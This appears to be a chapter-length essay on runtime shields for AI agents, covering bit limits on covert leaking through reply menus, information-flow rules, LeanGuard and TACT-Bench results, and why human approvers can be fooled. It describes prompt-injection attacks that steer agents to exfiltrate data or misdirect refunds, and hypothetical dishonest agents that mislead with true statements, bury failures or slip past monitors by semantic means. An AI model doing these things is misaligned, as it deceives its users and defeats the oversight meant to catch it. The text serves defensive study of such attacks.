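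Restricting an agent to eight fixed replies limits what it can leak, because each reply carries at most three bits. A six-digit passcode contains about 20 bits, so the agent would need at least seven replies to pass one on to an accomplice. The designer also has to count everything else the agent controls. If the agent may also stay silent, it has nine options, or about 3.2 bits. If it can send any of the eight replies at any minute within an hour, it has 480 options, or 8.9 bits.

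Bits measure how many alternatives a message can distinguish, not how much depends on the choice. A nurse who asks whether a patient is allergic to penicillin needs only one bit, and the wrong answer could kill the patient. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also had a menu of two replies, "guilty" and "innocent". His report told the judge much less than one bit about each defendant's guilt:

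```
Her uncertainty before the report (30% guilty):      0.88 bits
After "guilty" (60% of cases, belief 50%):           1 bit
After "innocent" (40% of cases, belief 0%):          0 bits
Average afterwards:  0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0             = 0.60 bits
Information gained:  0.88 − 0.60                   = 0.28 bits
```

Those 0.28 bits changed 60 verdicts out of 100.

The main advantage of a menu is that people can interpret each reply once, in advance, and attach a condition to it. For example, once somebody has decided which reply counts as confirming a booking, the rule that an agent may send it only after the booking tool has confirmed the booking can be checked exactly against the log. This doesn't work for "The release is ready", since no entry in a log settles whether that is true. A menu also doesn't stop an agent from picking a true reply that misleads, such as "Four tests passed".

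### Complete records and permitted sources

The company could drop that reply and have the shield copy all ten results from the log into the email. An agent might then hide the failures among 500 trivial passes. To prevent this, somebody other than the agent should choose one list of tests for every release, so that the table always has the same rows. The agent could still write below the table that the failures came from a faulty test server, and the manager would have to decide whether to believe it.

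A shield can also restrict which information may influence a message. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language for database queries. In their main example, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent then reads a sensitive file and tries to send an email. One rule blocks it:

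```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels pass along its arrows. The email depends on both documents because the agent saw them before writing it. The guarantee assumes that the recorded facts are accurate and, much like containment verification, that every action passes through the monitor before taking effect.

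*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such labels let a shield treat identical actions differently. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and repeats the upload command. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second because the copying changed the file's label.

These rules are exact because they don't depend on what the text says. As a result, FORGE's rule would also block an email to a customer about lunch if the agent had read both documents first. The alternative is to look for the secret in the text, which requires a judge again. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that belong to several groups at once, such as a health support group and a team at work. Whether the agent may pass something on depends on who asks, what the information is, where it would go and who currently belongs to which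 group. A program could find copied secrets in the agents' outputs, but recognizing paraphrased ones required a language model. The agents clearly needed some restraint, since OpenClaw running Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.7% of its legitimate tasks but disclosed protected information in 29.3% of trials.

A flow rule can stop some false messages. If no email to the accountant may depend on documents from outside, the agent can't pass on a forged notice about a supplier's bank details. It can't pass on a genuine one either, so suppliers would need another way to reach her. And if the agent invents a change of bank details itself, it breaks no flow rule. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that no formal runtime monitor can prevent a purely semantic attack, where the content is harmful but every flow is permitted.

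### LeanGuard: what got past a working shield

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, combined many rules of this kind in one shield and measured what it missed. They wrote the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, they wrote 45 rules for 43 tools. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

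- At least one permit covers the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies, such as having looked up an order before changing it.
- No prohibition applies.
- No check ended in an error, so missing data leads to a block.

Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies a separate logical definition of the policy. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge a customer's price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard never counts such text as evidence for its rules, so the text couldn't satisfy them even if it included a claim that the customer had agreed. LeanGuard checks instead for a record that the customer confirmed this exact exchange on a trusted screen.

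Without a shield, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something on this benchmark. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call took effect, which follows from its design. The more useful result is that when LeanGuard explained its blocks, the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without a shield (70.9% against 72.7%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against attacks, using a second benchmark, DTap. In a direct attack, the malicious instructions come from the person giving the agent its task, and in an indirect one they are hidden in material the agent reads. For this benchmark, they used a separate template of eight rules with contracts for 199 tools. The agents had permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything, make bookings or send emails.

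| | No shield | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Benign tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Telecoms only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecoms only: benign tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Attacks through the text of a reply alone | 41.0% | 30.2% |

The fall in benign tasks solved is weak evidence about shields in general. Of the 1,918 benign cases that agents solved only without LeanGuard, about half failed because the shield blocked the agent from registering a patient in the medical tasks. Another 810 needed some other change that nobody had authorized. In telecoms, where benign tasks seldom require changes, the shield did not reduce the number of benign tasks solved. Sankar and colleagues point out that the read-only setting overstates the protection, since a company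 that lets its agent make bookings gives attackers more to exploit.

The last row of the table matters most for messages. It covers customer service and travel tasks in which the benchmark judged an attack solely by what the agent wrote. Nearly a third of these attacks still worked with LeanGuard in place. LeanGuard doesn't check replies, so it isn't obvious why the rate fell at all. Blocked calls may have changed how some conversations went. The two figures also cover somewhat different conversations, because some grew too long to score.

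Across all of DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. It had allowed no call that changed anything in any of them, and no call at all in 158. The agents misstated the amount of a bill, asked for card details under a false pretext, made false claims about company policy or gave a manipulated diagnosis. In the medical tasks, direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, never succeeded. Five other kinds of direct attack, including one that got the agent to ignore a patient's allergy, still succeeded at rates between 21.4% and 37.0%.

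### Guards that don't see the conversation

Even a rule about actions can depend on what somebody said. A company might forbid its agent to charge a fee before explaining it to the customer, and a shield that sees only tool calls and the database can't tell whether the agent explained it. *TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a shield with this limitation to one that reads the conversation. In its simulated shop, the customer manipulates the agent rather than the reverse. One customer returns a speaker and wants the refund as a new gift card sent to a different email address, which the shop's policy forbids without prior approval. If the agent refuses, she works through a list of ten tactics, such as saying that its records must be out of date or that a colleague has already agreed.

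Without a guard, six leading models failed in 39.3% of such conversations on average, either by calling a forbidden tool or by not completing the legitimate request the customer fell back on. Tool-Guard, which applies fixed checks to the call, the database and earlier tool results, reduced the failure rate to 30.9%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues note that it can miss violations that show only in the dialogue. Policy-Guard, a language model that also reads the dialogue, reduced the rate to 29.9%.

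The extra information therefore gained about one percentage point, but it came with many more blocked calls. In ordinary conversations with honest customers, Tool-Guard blocked at most 5.9% of the calls that would have changed something, while Policy-Guard blocked between 18.4% and 38.3% across models. Some of those blocks were justified, but the difference is still a good argument for using fixed checks wherever the relevant facts are in a database. The customer's gift card is such a case, because her account either contains a matching approval or doesn't.

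### Checking the payment instead of the email

The company loses money when the accountant pays, and a payment is a typed action with an amount and an account number. The company can therefore put a shield on its payment system. In the Datalog notation, the rule might be:

```
Deny(p) :- Payment(p), not VerifiedAccount(p).
```

This rule holds regardless of what the agent wrote or what the accountant believes, so enforcing it doesn't require judging the email or modeling her. It also covers the case where the agent passes on a forged notice that it believes is real.

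The rule protects only what it covers. An email could still persuade the accountant to pay a verified supplier twice, or to delay a payment until the supplier stops delivering. Most companies will also want an exception for emergencies, but if a director can override the rule, a dishonest agent has a reason to write to the director.

### An approver is another reader

Somebody also has to verify the accounts. Suppose the agent passes on 1,000 notices about changed bank details, of which 20 are forged, and a supervisor checks each one by reading the agent's email. The agent writes the same kind of email for forged notices as for genuine ones. If the supervisor approves 95% of what she reads, she approves 19 forged notices and 931 genuine ones, so 2% of the approved notices are forged, the same share as before she checked. A second supervisor who reads the same emails would also leave the share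 at 2%.

Suppose she phones each supplier instead, and the calls confirm all 980 genuine changes and only one of the forged ones. The share of forged notices among the confirmed changes falls to about 0.1%. Calling helps because the result depends on whether the notice is genuine, unlike her reaction to the email.

Formal approval rules don't usually make this distinction. FORGE can require an approval before a protected action, and LeanGuard can require an independent review of a text before the agent publishes it. Sankar and colleagues say such a review shows only that a second party approved the text, not that the text is correct. Their confirmation rule does stop an agent from getting approval for one payment and then making another, because each confirmation applies to one action with exact arguments and works only once. In the DTap template, it also expires after ten minutes. But a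 supervisor who sees the correct amount and account number on a trusted screen still has to decide whether the account belongs to the supplier. If she checks the agent's email to decide, she is in the same position as the accountant.

More effort doesn't necessarily solve this. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong programs that they could have tested more thoroughly. Replacing the supervisor with a language model doesn't necessarily solve it either. The models in TACT-Bench read customers' messages and controlled refunds and passwords, and customers talked them into forbidden actions. When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the average failure rate rose from 39.3% to 56.3%. People may respond differently, but a supervisor who has approved a hundred honest requests from an agent has at least as much reason to trust the next one as those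 models had.

Evidence is independent here if it would have been the same whatever the agent had written. The phone call is independent if the supervisor takes the number from an old contract, but not if she takes it from the agent's email, because a dishonest agent could supply an accomplice's number.

FORGE's graph comes close to expressing this condition. If a person sees a message from the agent and then approves something, the graph records that the message may have influenced the approval. Rejecting every approval with such a history would be too strict, because even a good check can depend on the agent's message. The supervisor, for example, phones the supplier only because the agent's email prompted her to. A more practical rule is that no account counts as verified until the supplier has confirmed it through a portal, with credentials that the agent doesn't have. For software releases,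 the shipping system can read the results directly from the test server and refuse any build that fails a fixed set of tests. The manager then can't ship a failing build, whatever she thinks of it, although she can still be wrong about problems that the tests don't cover.

### Votes, private choices and beliefs

A reader's later action can be checked only if someone has the authority to inspect and block it. Companies have that authority over their own payments, but nobody should have it over votes. To enforce a rule against votes based on false beliefs, an official would have to examine both the vote and the voter's reasons, which the secret ballot exists to prevent. A single vote also wouldn't show the harm, since the same vote can follow from a lie or from years of reflection.

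Private choices raise a similar problem. If a chatbot persuades a man to leave his wife, no institution has the right to demand independent evidence before he goes. When the choice is a purchase, the company can sometimes delay its side of the transaction. It could wait two weeks before charging the customer who renewed her fitness app out of guilt, and let her cancel in the meantime. That helps only if she reconsiders in time, and part of a message's effect can outlast the wait.

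A pharmacy's computer can check for allergies before it releases a drug, even if a chatbot has told the patient that she has none. But some messages do harm by preventing an action. If the chatbot tells her that a lump is harmless and she doesn't see a doctor, a shield has no action to check, and it can't make her go.

Beliefs can also be harmful in themselves. If an agent convinces a woman that her colleagues despise her, she is worse off even if she never acts on the belief.
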